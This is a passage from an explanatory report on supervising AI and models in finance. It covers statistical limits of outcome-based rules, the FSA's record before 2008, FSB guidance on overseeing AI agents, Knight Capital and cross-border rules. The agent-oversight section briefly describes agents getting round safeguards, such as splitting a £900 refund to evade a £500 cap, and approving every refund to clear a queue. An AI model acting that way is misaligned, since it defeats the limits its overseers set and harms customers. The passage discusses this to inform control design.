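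Rare severe losses produce almost no data. Suppose a trading model has run for 1,000 trading days, or about four years, without one. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of days without a severe loss gives the highest daily risk that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. That is 0.3 percent a day, or one severe loss about every 16 months. So after four years without a severe loss, a supervisor still cannot tell whether the model is safe or the bank has been lucky.

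### How many loans it takes to spot a worse model

When results do appear, a lender needs a lot of them to distinguish a worse model from bad luck. Suppose that 3 percent of borrowers defaulted under the old model and that the new one raises the true rate to 3.5 percent, which is one extra default in every 200 loans. By convention, a good test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of loans *n* that the test needs from each model is:

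*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two default rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. The bracket, which measures how much defaults vary by chance, is about 0.0629. The gap between the rates is 0.005, which squares to 0.000025. The formula gives about 19,700 loans from each model. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many loans, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

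The table assumes that the lender already has enough loans from the old model and only has to wait for the new ones.

| Default rate rises from 3% to | Loans needed from each model | Time to make them at 7,000 a month | Time to make them at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 19,700 | Under 3 months | Over 8 years |
| 4% | 5,300 | About 3 weeks | Over 2 years |
| 5% | 1,500 | About a week | 7 to 8 months |
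| 6% | 750 | About 3 days | Under 4 months |

Both lenders must then wait another year or so for the last loans to default or not.

An outcome-based limit on defaults would be unreliable for the small lender because it makes only 2,400 loans a year. With one year's loans from each model, it could reliably detect only a rise in the default rate from 3 percent to about 4.5 percent. If a supervisor set the limit at 3.5 percent, a lender whose true rate was 3 percent would exceed it by chance about one year in fifteen, and one whose true rate was 4 percent would meet it about one year in nine. A supervisor could instead pool the results of lenders that rent the same model. Twenty such lenders would make 19,700 loans in five months, although their customers may differ enough to make the comparison less clear.

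The large bank also has trouble detecting changes within groups of its customers. If one borrower in ten is self-employed, it needs more than two years of lending to detect the same rise among them. Its trial loans are also less conclusive than they looked. Of the 150 refused women to whom it lent, 12 defaulted, or 8 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 13 percent, so the bank can't be sure that it meets its own 10 percent limit. But the gap between these women and the refused men, 20 percent of whom defaulted, is too wide to be easily explained by chance.

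### Gaming the number

When a number decides whether a firm is penalised, the firm has a reason to improve that number by any means. The best-known example is Volkswagen. US law limited diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions and left the engineering to the manufacturer, which made it an outcome-based rule. Regulators checked compliance with a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, after university researchers had measured emissions on real journeys, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

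A lender can game a target without committing fraud. If a supervisor caps defaults, the lender can give struggling borrowers new loans to repay the old ones, or stop lending to applicants who look risky. If the supervisor caps the gap between men's and women's refusal rates, the lender can narrow it by refusing more men.

Black thinks that precise targets are as easy to game as detailed rules, and that a broad aim such as acting fairly is much harder to game. Firms still try, though. British firms once argued that surveys of satisfied customers proved they had sold suitable products. Their regulator replied that people who cannot assess a complicated product may be happy with an unsuitable one. Broad aims also bring back the uncertainty that Kaplow's rules avoid. A supervisor that wants numbers can make gaming harder by pairing measures such as defaults and refusals, where lowering one tends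 to raise the other, and by collecting some data itself without warning, as the researchers did on the road.

### What happened in Britain before 2008

The regulator in that argument was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British finance until 2013. In 2007, it announced that it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules, although its rulebook still ran to several thousand pages. That September, customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. In October 2008, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

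The FSA turned out to need more supervisors to judge firms by results. In the last report of its *Banking Crisis* inquiry, Parliament's Treasury Committee found that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in March 2009 that principles do not work with people who have no principles. According to the law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), he promised more intrusive supervision, with 280 extra staff and judgements about what firms were likely to do next.

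The FSA at first argued that its approach was sound but that it had applied it badly. In March 2008 it published an internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock, admitting that too few staff had worked on the bank, that they had not pressed the bank's managers about its vulnerable business model, and that FSA managers had not checked their work. The FSA's board still reaffirmed its support for outcomes-focused regulation.

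Black gives some evidence for this defence. Under its principle of treating customers fairly, the FSA had set firms six outcomes for retail customers and made them test their own sales staff with mystery shoppers. In the year to 2008, 44 percent of its enforcement actions relied on principles alone, up from 30 percent the year before. The FSA applied none of this rigour to supervising the soundness of large banks, so Black suggests that it may not have been principles-based enough. But its retail record was worse than this implies. Firms later paid about £38 billion in redress for mis-sold payment protection insurance, including policies they sold while the FSA was running this retail programme.

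The failure of RBS is harder for defenders of outcome-based supervision to explain. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concluded that, unlike at Northern Rock, the fault lay mostly in the supervisory approach itself. Senior FSA managers had deliberately given low priority to whether banks could pay their debts as they fell due, and politicians had pressed for light-touch supervision. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister that the FSA spent only a fraction of what American regulators spent on supervising banks of similar size.

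But that approach was hardly outcome-based. As Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told Parliament, supervisors made sure procedures and systems were in place and left the decisions to management. Detailed rules did badly too. International capital rules, which the FSA thought sophisticated, let RBS operate with a core capital ratio that the FSA later put at about 2 percent under the stricter post-crisis definition. The new requirement was 9.5 percent. *The Turner Review*, published in March 2009, blamed the lack of a system-wide view far more than mistakes in supervising particular firms. The crisis is therefore weak evidence against judging firms by results, and much stronger evidence against trusting their own procedures without testing them.

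It also showed how little "responsible for results" can mean. The FSA punished nobody in RBS's top management for the bank's failure, because a bank's failure did not by itself make its managers liable under the law. RBS had agreed to take part in buying a Dutch bank, ABN AMRO, after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from it. The FSA's lawyers saw almost no chance of winning a case about this, since no code defined adequate investigation and other contested takeovers had gone ahead on similarly little information. Nobody had agreed beforehand what the standard required, and it could not be settled afterwards. Under Britain's present Senior Managers Regime, executives are still judged on whether they took reasonable steps, so a supervisor that wants to hold somebody responsible for a lending model will need to say fairly soon what those steps are.

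### Ways to see results sooner

Testing before launch costs least. A bank can run a new model on old applications and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. Ideally the applications are more recent than the model's training data, so that the test resembles real use. But the selective labels problem still applies, and the test cannot account for a shock that is absent from the old data, such as a pandemic.

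The bank learns more by comparing the new model with the old one on the same applications. Suppose that each model would approve 7,000 people a month and that they agree on 6,750 of them. Any difference in defaults must come from the 250 whom only the old model would approve and the 250 whom only the new model would approve, so the bank temporarily lends to both groups. If 6 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second would default, the bank needs about 350 loans to each group to detect the difference, which it can make in six weeks. The same difference raises the default rate on all the bank's loans only from 3 percent to 3.2 percent, and detecting that by comparing whole portfolios would take about 100,000 loans from each model. The bank makes some extra bad loans this way, and it still learns nothing about people whom both models refuse.

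Leading indicators let a supervisor judge results sooner. Coglianese and Lazer count a result as measurable if government can project it accurately from something else, as it can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from a plant's inputs. For loans, an early missed payment might be a suitable indicator. If 6 percent of borrowers miss a payment in their first three months and a worse model raises that to 7 percent, a lender needs about 9,500 loans from each model to detect the difference, half as many as for defaults, and waits three months instead of a year. But the lender can make the indicator useless by offering every borrower a payment holiday at the start. For wrongful refusals, the share of appeals that succeed is a rough indicator, though it misses people who never appeal.

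Regular reporting lets a supervisor compare firms and pool data from small ones. American mortgage lenders have to report both refused and approved applications, along with applicants' race and sex, so regulators and researchers can look for disparities across the market. Examiners can use the data to decide which lenders to ask for their tests, but not to determine whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

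A supervisor can also allow a trial with a limited number of real customers. The FCA has run a "sandbox" for such trials since 2016. Keeping trials small protects customers but limits what anybody can learn. If a lender tries a model on 500 borrowers and compares them with 500 others, it can reliably detect a higher default rate only if the rate is more than double that of the comparison group. A small trial is better at finding unexpected failures, such as a form that self-employed people can't complete.

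### Four uses compared

| Use | When the result appears | What stays hidden | Rules that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud alerts | Usually within days or weeks | Frauds that the customer never notices | Outcome-based, with a limit on false alarms |
| Insurance pricing | Prices at once, claims after a year or more | Claims of people who did not buy | Outcome-based for prices, process for claims models |
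| Consumer credit | A year or more | Repayment by refused applicants | Outcome-based for large lenders' approved loans, process rules and appeals for refusals |
| Investment advice | Many years, mixed with luck | What other advice would have earned | Process rules and checks on the advice itself |

Outcome-based rules suit fraud alerts best. If a bank blocks 1,000 card payments and texts the customers, and 800 reply that the payment was theirs, it knows by the next morning that at least 80 percent of its alerts were false. Customers also report most of the frauds it missed. Criminals keep changing their methods, so a prescribed check would soon be out of date. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, and they choose how to prevent the scams. These firms still have a reason to block too many honest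 payments, because they pay for the frauds while customers bear most of the inconvenience. A supervisor could limit these false alarms. European Banking Authority officials instead ask banks to keep a person involved. Process rules are more realistic for money laundering, because banks seldom learn whether a transaction they reported was criminal.

An insurance supervisor can see prices immediately and can ask an insurer to rerun its pricing model with one detail changed. The FCA relied on this in January 2022, when it banned home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The rule sets a result, leaves the model to the insurer and is fairly easy to check, although an insurer can comply by raising prices for new customers instead of lowering them for existing ones. It takes longer to establish whether a price matches the customer's risk. Motor insurers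 get useful claims data within a year or two, while a life insurer may wait decades and a flood insurer may see one severe flood in a generation. For life and flood models, a supervisor has to rely on how the insurer built and tested them.

Consumer credit falls between these uses, and lenders' incentives make it harder to supervise by results. A bank already watches defaults because they cost it money, but it has little reason to look for wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals therefore most need a regulator's attention, but they are also the hardest outcome to measure. A supervisor could require a large lender to make trial loans to some refused applicants, and judge the results. A small lender could show that its supplier had tested the model on enough borrowers, and could give each refused applicant a good way to appeal.

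Investment returns are close to useless for judging advice. If advice leaves clients 1 percentage point a year worse off than a suitable benchmark, and that gap varies by about 5 points from year to year, the usual statistical test would need about 200 years of returns to detect the shortfall. Adding clients barely helps, because the same markets move all their portfolios. A supervisor can only judge whether the advice suited the client when it was given, using what was known then, such as the fees, the client's plans for the money and the penalty for early withdrawal. Mystery shoppers or a panel of experts can check a sample of conversations. Hong Kong requires a person to check the advice before the client sees it. For advice that a retired client would act on once and could not reverse, that requirement is easier to defend than a similar rule would be for fraud alerts, provided that the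 person checks suitability as well as facts.

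## How can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can review?

People cannot approve every action of AI agents that act thousands of times an hour, but they can set limits that software enforces, approve the few actions that would be costly or impossible to undo, and stop the agents when something goes wrong. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended a mix of these controls in June 2026 and tightened its advice on agents in October. Trading firms have used similar controls for years, because their algorithms place orders faster than anyone could read them. One firm that relied on staff to notice a fault lost more than $460 million in 2012.

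### 50,000 actions a day

Suppose the invented bank uses AI agents to handle refunds, payments, changes of address and requests to move a loan instalment, and the agents together take 50,000 actions a day. Having a person check each action for two minutes would take about 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 people working eight hours without a break. Some actions also could not wait two minutes, such as a euro instant payment, which has to arrive within ten seconds.

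Now suppose that software passes only 2 percent of the actions to staff, those involving a large sum, a new payee or a customer in distress. That leaves 1,000 checks a day, which about four people can do. If 0.1 percent of all actions, or 50 a day, are harmful, such as a refund to a fraudster, and the software picks out 80 percent of them, staff see 40 and the other ten take effect unreviewed.

Reviewers will also miss some of the harmful actions they see. In the baggage-search experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets when 1 percent of images contained a target, and the table applies that miss rate to the bank's reviewers. The third row adds a second AI system that checks the 49,000 actions the trigger let through. It catches six of the ten harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

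| What staff review | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions that take effect each day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| The 2 percent that the trigger selects | 4 | 22 |
| The same, plus the second system's alerts | 6 | 18 |
| Everything | 208 | 15 |

Reviewing every action takes 204 more people than reviewing 2 percent, and stops seven more harmful actions a day. If a reviewer costs £250 a day, the extra staff pay for themselves only if the average harmful action costs more than about £7,300. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of reviewing everything, because reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of harmful actions when one in a thousand of the actions they see is harmful than when one in 25 is.

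The second system helps only if its mistakes differ from the trigger's. If both miss refunds split into small amounts, the second system adds only false alarms, which the bank has hired two people to review.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's warning that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps to reach a result and err at any of them. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, about 18 percent of 200-step tasks contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who sees only the finished payment may never learn that the agent opened the wrong customer's file at step 40.

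Few banks have reached these volumes in work that matters to customers. British firms mostly use agents to make recommendations, which people then carry out. But adoption is spreading. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that 52 percent of financial firms in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey had adopted agents, including the 29 percent still running pilots.

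### Limits, triggers and monitors

The simplest control is to make a harmful action impossible. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board advises firms to define actions that an agent may not take and to give each agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that reschedules loan instalments doesn't need permission to send money. Such a limit takes no reviewing time, and it holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. However, a tightly restricted agent can do less useful work.

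For payments, the FSB suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a set value, or that agents have no direct access to payment systems. Suppose a bank's agents make 6,000 payments a day totalling £6 million, and the 120 payments above £10,000 account for £3.6 million of that total. Spending ten minutes on each of the 120 would take two and a half full-time reviewers and cover 60 percent of the money. Splitting £40,000 into five payments of £8,000 would avoid review, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total paid to any one payee.

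Triggers can depend on performance as well as money. The FSB draft suggests moving between forms of oversight when a performance measure changes or a customer asks. The bank might let agents issue refunds alone while customers dispute fewer than 1 percent of them, and go back to having staff approve each one if the share passes 2 percent. Disputes can arrive weeks after the refund, so the bank would also want a quicker signal, such as the FSB's example of an agent opening more customer records than its task requires.

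Other software has to do much of this monitoring. The FSB accepts that AI may need to monitor AI, provided that the firm and its staff remain accountable. According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some members were experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another.

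A bank can also have people approve the rules that a system follows instead of its individual decisions. The Asian Banker describes a large bank, the subject of an FSB case study, that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Spending two minutes on each would occupy about 333,000 people. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it goes live. The system has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses over half a year were more than 20 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier. The fall doesn't show how much the analysts contributed. But they have an advantage over people approving single payments, because they can test a proposed rule on last month's transactions and count how many honest customers it would have blocked.

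The FSB also wants each agent to have its own documented identifier. If thirty agents share one login, the bank's records can't show which of them changed a customer's address, and the bank may have to shut down all thirty to stop one. Britain's FCA plans to work with the industry and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity and the authority people delegate to them, according to Freshfields. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are useful to a supervisor because customers have no reason to complain when a bank stops a bad payment in time.

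A kill switch stops the agents altogether or, in the graduated version that the FSB describes, hands their work back to people in stages. Finding enough people to take over is difficult. If the hypothetical bank has four reviewers on duty and switches off all its agents at noon, thousands of customers will be waiting by evening. Car lenders had a similar problem during the pandemic, when their underwriters were too busy to take over many decisions from the models. A staged switch helps because the bank can stop the agents from making payments while they continue to process address changes.

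### What the FSB changed in October

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, it now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The June draft mentioned approval at "appropriate checkpoints", but its triggers were mainly for switching between forms of oversight. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks of agents. Several incidents in which AI systems got round their safeguards had also worried policymakers.

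The FSB's draft had advised firms to adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It also dropped this comparison from the final text, which instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

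Comparing an agent to a clerk has some merit, since both need an identity, a spending limit and somebody responsible for them. But the comparison leads people to expect the wrong failures. A clerk told to clear the refund queue by five o'clock knows not to approve every refund, while an agent might approve them all. A manager who has watched a clerk for a year can guess how the clerk will behave next week, but an agent's supplier may replace its model over the weekend.

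The changes leave firms a lot of freedom. The FSB's practices are voluntary, and one bank could set its "clear" trigger at a payment of £1,000 while another sets it at £100,000. But the final text adds an expectation that the bank decides on the trigger in advance, which gives an examiner something definite to ask about.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The European Union's algorithmic trading regulation, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires software to check each order before it is sent, but does not require a person to approve ordinary orders. The firm's system must block an order if its price is too far from the market or its value or volume is too large, and must cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. After an algorithm has traded a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff must also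 monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses.

People handle the exceptions. If a trader wants to send an order that the controls have blocked, RTS 6 allows it only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The rule is prescriptive because it names the controls, but it lets the firm set the limits.

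Much of the case for such controls comes from a failure at Knight Capital, an American broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in an order of October 2013. When Knight installed new trading code, a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new system's settings accidentally switched on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server began processing customers' orders and kept sending more orders after it had filled them.

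The faulty system was handling only 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions. It lost over $460 million on these positions, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

Knight's average trade was about 100 shares, so requiring a person to approve large orders would have caught almost none of them. Together, the trades increased Knight's unwanted positions by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that average pace, a connected limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

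Staff had several chances to stop it too. Knight's system sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The main risk-monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, so it depended on people watching it. When staff tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident. American rules had required automated controls on orders since 2011, and Knight was fined for breaking them, so the rules were not enough without somebody testing the controls.

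### How far the comparison holds

The lesson about totals also applies to payment agents, which can do great damage through many small transactions. The comparison with share trading is weaker for agents that write to customers. Software can instantly check a share order's price and size against a limit, but a letter to a bereaved borrower has no such numbers to check. A bank can limit how many letters an agent sends in an hour, but no numerical limit will prevent it from sending a cruel one.

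Orders also leave a trading firm through a few connections to exchanges, so a single set of checks can cover them all, whereas an agent may act through email, the customer database, the payment system and other firms' agents. When a control blocks an agent, it might look for another way to finish the job, which a conventional trading algorithm doesn't do. If a bank caps refunds at £500 and tells an agent to settle a £900 complaint, the agent could issue two refunds and treat the task as done.

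People may also stop an agent too late. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a loss, but a bank has no comparable way to recover a customer file that its agent has emailed to a stranger.

Agents at different firms may also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that trading agents which respond alike to the same prompts could amplify swings in a market under stress. A firm's own kill switch offers little protection, because each firm's agents may appear to be behaving normally. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stock exchanges already halt trading after sharp falls, but a switch aimed at AI would have to identify which orders came from AI agents. It would also stop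 sound agents that were buying while others sold, so regulators would have to set the trigger carefully.

Breeden raised this in June as a possibility to explore. By the end of September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In February, members of the AI Consortium, which advises the Bank and the FCA, had discussed a version for individual firms. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a suggestion that firms fit predefined circuit breakers to some higher-risk uses. Some members asked whether controls designed for particular AI uses were compatible with technology-neutral regulation. RTS 6 suggests that regulators can combine the two, because it applies only to algorithmic trading and has coexisted with general conduct rules for years.

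### Who still needs a person's approval?

Some officials doubt that checking individual outputs is the right approach, even when staff have time to do it. Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that regulators consider this an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI. One version of the article attributes this view to executives of the Bank of England and the FSB, another to executives of the Bank and IOSCO. The view attributed to the Bank fits with Breeden's doubts about having a person approve everything an agent does. Firms at the Bank's roundtables also thought that agents challenged the human-in-the-loop concept.

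A manager responsible for the whole process has a reason to install and test limits, which a reviewer clearing a queue has no power to do. But this responsibility works mainly through fear of later consequences. Knight's managers were responsible for their trading system, yet the firm had no working limit on the account that mattered.

The industry association GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to avoid wording that could be read as requiring human oversight in all circumstances. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work as well as human oversight and be easier to sustain than manual steps that add nothing. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by its effectiveness, regardless of what formal review step exists. GFMA also opposed the "synthetic employees" comparison. It said firms need to monitor agents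 while they run, because approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities can change afterwards.

GFMA's members would save money if supervisors agreed, but the staffing figures support its view of routine work. GFMA and the FSB also disagree less than the letter implies, because the FSB's draft already let firms scale oversight to the risk. GFMA's argument about low-risk uses doesn't count against having a person approve a £50,000 payment, and the FSB's final text became stricter specifically for higher-risk uses.

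The case for keeping human approval is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose 300 of the bank's 50,000 daily actions are irreversible, such as large payments to new payees, sales of a customer's investments or the deletion of records. Spending ten minutes on each takes 50 hours a day, the work of about six people, and gives reviewers five times as long per action as universal review would. The American OCC already considers reversibility when it sorts AI uses by risk. Mills's scale of autonomy allows a similar mixture, since a person can approve some of an agent's actions and observe the rest.

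This also allows the bank to let its agents hold a suspicious payment without approval, because staff can release it an hour later, but require approval to send one. The delay does inconvenience honest customers, and it could do serious harm to one who is buying a house that afternoon.

People who approve irreversible actions can start signing off without checking, like any other reviewers, and here too they need information that the system lacks. An agent that a fraudster has deceived will write a convincing account of why the payee is genuine. A reviewer who calls the customer on the number the bank has held for years is much more likely to discover the fraud.

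People also cannot always tell beforehand which actions they can undo. If an agent wrongly reports a missed payment to a credit agency, the bank can correct the record in minutes once somebody notices, but by then another lender may have refused the borrower a mortgage because of it.

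## What do divergent rules cost a firm that works in many countries?

Divergent rules burden an international bank mostly with duplicate paperwork, local review staff and delay, and only rarely with outright contradictions. A bank that used one lending model in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and Thailand could meet most of the five countries' requirements with one set of tests, one inventory and a team that hears appeals, then add whatever else each authority requires. The total cost is uncertain. Trade associations complain of regulatory fragmentation, where one firm must meet several sets of requirements for the same activity, but they give no figures, and each official estimate covers a single law or package.

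### One refused applicant in five countries

Suppose the hypothetical bank uses the same conventional model to score consumer loans in all five countries, and the model rejects a self-employed plasterer in each. The table shows the rules that apply in December 2026 and the start dates of duties not yet in force.

| Country | Who reviews | What the bank documents | What the authority receives | What the applicant may demand |
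|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | From December 2027, a trained person able to override any result | From December 2027, a technical file, logs and a fundamental rights assessment | From December 2027, the assessment's results and reports of serious incidents | An explanation, a person and a review |
| United Kingdom | The bank decides | Customer outcomes and, at larger banks, model validation | Each senior manager's statement of duties, nothing specific to AI | A person and a chance to contest, if nobody was meaningfully involved |
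| United States | The bank decides | Model tests, reasons for refusal, application records for 25 months | Whatever examiners ask for | The specific reasons, and in Colorado a human review from January 2027 |
| Singapore | The bank decides, in proportion to risk, by October 2028 | An inventory entry and a risk rating, from October 2027 | Whatever examiners ask for | Nothing binding under the AI guidelines |
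| Thailand | Someone who participates or oversees | Evidence of that involvement | Whatever examiners ask for | Nothing binding, though official guidance recommends a human review |

The rules in the customer column are the easiest to satisfy with one control. If the bank lets every refused applicant ask for an explanation, submit new facts and have the decision reviewed by someone who can overturn it, it meets the German and British rules, meets most of Colorado's, and does more than Singapore or Thailand asks. The bank can use the same reviewers and override button everywhere.

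A firm can also reuse much of its model testing across countries. American examiners, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and Singapore's MAS all expect a bank to have tested its model properly, so its validators can write one report for all three. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the rules as "converging in substance but diverging in form", and says Britain and the EU increasingly differ in regulatory technique rather than intensity.

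Some demands do add work. The fundamental rights assessment, which Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires before a lender first uses a credit-scoring model, has no equivalent in the other four countries. The bank must describe who the model affects, how it could harm them, who oversees it and what happens when it goes wrong. Much of that will already be in the Singapore risk rating, but the bank has to rewrite it in the European form and send the results to the German supervisor. The American refusal letter must give specific reasons and normally go out within 30 days. The UK's Consumer Duty requires figures on how different groups of customers fare, which a model validation report seldom contains.

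Conflicts appear only when a bank insists on an identical system everywhere. A British lender can usually justify asking applicants their sex to check whether its model treats women worse. Asking the same question on an American car loan form would generally break Regulation B, which also forbids lenders to score marital status. Britain's Equality Act does not protect married people from discrimination in services, so scoring marital status may be lawful there. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from assessing a borrower with social network data or sensitive data such as health records. The bank can obey all of these rules, because each protects its own country's applicants. It can drop the input everywhere or keep local versions of the model.

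A shared review desk has a similar problem. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, so the bank would need safeguards such as standard contractual clauses before sending a German plasterer's tax return to an officer in Bangkok. The officer would also need to read German.

### Where the money goes

Differing definitions cause trouble for firms before any review begins. The industry association GFMA told the FSB in July that its members already see fragmentation within some regions over matters as basic as definitions, adding "unnecessary complexity and cost". GFMA has an interest in lighter rules, but the example it gives is real. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. American and British supervisors clearly treat such a scorecard as a model, but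 its status is contested in the EU. The European Central Bank asked in March 2026 that such methods be expressly excluded from the high-risk class because people can readily interpret them.

Counting AI systems for the inventory is harder still. Suppose the bank rents one language model and runs 30 agents on it in each of five countries. The inventory could list one system or 150 uses, which at four hours an entry would take either four hours or 600. ASIFMA, the Asian member of GFMA, raised this problem with MAS in January. It also asked which uses count as Singaporean: those that serve clients booked there, those that staff in Singapore operate, or any global platform with some link to the country. If an officer in Singapore uses AI to review Thai loans, that use would fit the second definition but not the first.

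Firms also have to produce duplicate documents. The AI Act's allowance for banks' existing governance cuts repetition inside Europe but doesn't reduce the paperwork for Singapore. The duplication is worst in incident reporting. If a faulty agent leaked the files of German and British applicants, the bank would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority in each country. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, it would also have to send its German financial supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major. The same few people would have to write all these reports while trying to stop the leak.

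Hearing appeals from one refused applicant in twenty takes officers 75 hours a month in each country. A single team of two or three could hear the appeals from all five. But the officers have to read local tax returns, talk to applicants in their language and know local law, so the bank will probably need at least one person in each country and a second to cover holidays. It would then be training ten people for the work of two or three, though they could spend the rest of their time on other jobs.

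Delay can cost a bank more than staffing does. Suppose a new model would save the bank €50,000 a month in each of five countries, and the German file takes six months longer than the others. If the bank holds the launch everywhere until Germany is ready, it gives up €1.2 million in the other four countries. Launching earlier in those four avoids the loss, but the bank then has to run and monitor two models for half a year. The same staff will also have to prepare for two sets of rules at once, because Singapore's first deadline falls eight weeks before the EU's high-risk duties begin.

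Finally, a firm may decide not to serve a market at all. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of profit in a small market. If local additions cost €40,000 a year and the bank earns €100 a loan, they take 40 percent of the profit in a country where it makes 1,000 loans a year, and about half a percent where it makes 84,000. Borrowers in the small market would lose a lender, and no regulator would record a breach. Good examples from consumer lending are hard to find. A better-known case is Apple, which kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, roughly half a year after the American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Apple wanted to win a dispute with Brussels, so its explanation deserves some caution.

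Some of the cost comes from AI suppliers rather than regulators. GFMA also points out that the large suppliers each have their own guardrails, audit logs and control screens, and that controls a bank builds for one supplier may not work with another. Identical laws in all five countries would not remove that cost.

### When EU law reaches a bank based elsewhere

Article 2 of the AI Act covers three situations that matter to a bank. The Act applies to providers that put a system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are based, and to deployers established in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The preamble narrows this last situation to output that the firm intends for use there.

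Where the plasterer lives therefore matters more than her nationality. If a Frenchwoman living in Manchester asks the bank's British subsidiary for a loan, the Act does not apply, because the score is for use in Britain. If she lives in Lyon and the British subsidiary lends to her there, the Act applies even if the computer and every employee are in Leeds. *AI in financial services: emerging global norms* (2026), a paper from the International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), gives similar examples, including an American bank that lends automatically to EU residents and a Singaporean insurer that underwrites policies sold in the EU.

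From January 2027, this will matter less for lending. EU banking law will then generally require a foreign bank to open a branch in a member state before lending to customers there, and the branch would bring the bank within the Act anyway.

If a bank based in Frankfurt lends in Bangkok through a branch, the branch is legally part of the German company. The deployer is then established in the EU, and on a plain reading the EU AI Act covers the use of the bank's AI model on Thai applicants. If the bank lends through a separate Thai subsidiary that runs its own model, the Act probably doesn't apply. Courts have not tested either reading. A bank could therefore change its duties under the Act by changing its corporate structure, even if its loans stayed the same.

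The IRSG paper overstates the duties of suppliers covered by the Act. It lists fraud detection, money-laundering checks and automated investment advice among the services whose suppliers must meet the Act's standards. The Act may well apply to those suppliers, but these uses are not normally high-risk, so the suppliers would have at most the lighter duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

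The IRSG also argues that the Act in effect applies to the whole enterprise, because varying a system from country to country is impractical. That is persuasive for a language-model platform that a bank runs centrally for 60,000 employees, but weaker for credit scoring, where lenders already tend to build separate scorecards for different countries because the credit bureaus, tax documents and borrowers differ. One model in five countries makes the rules easy to compare, but a real bank would more often share its testing methods, inventory and committees across countries than a single model.

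### What the estimates show

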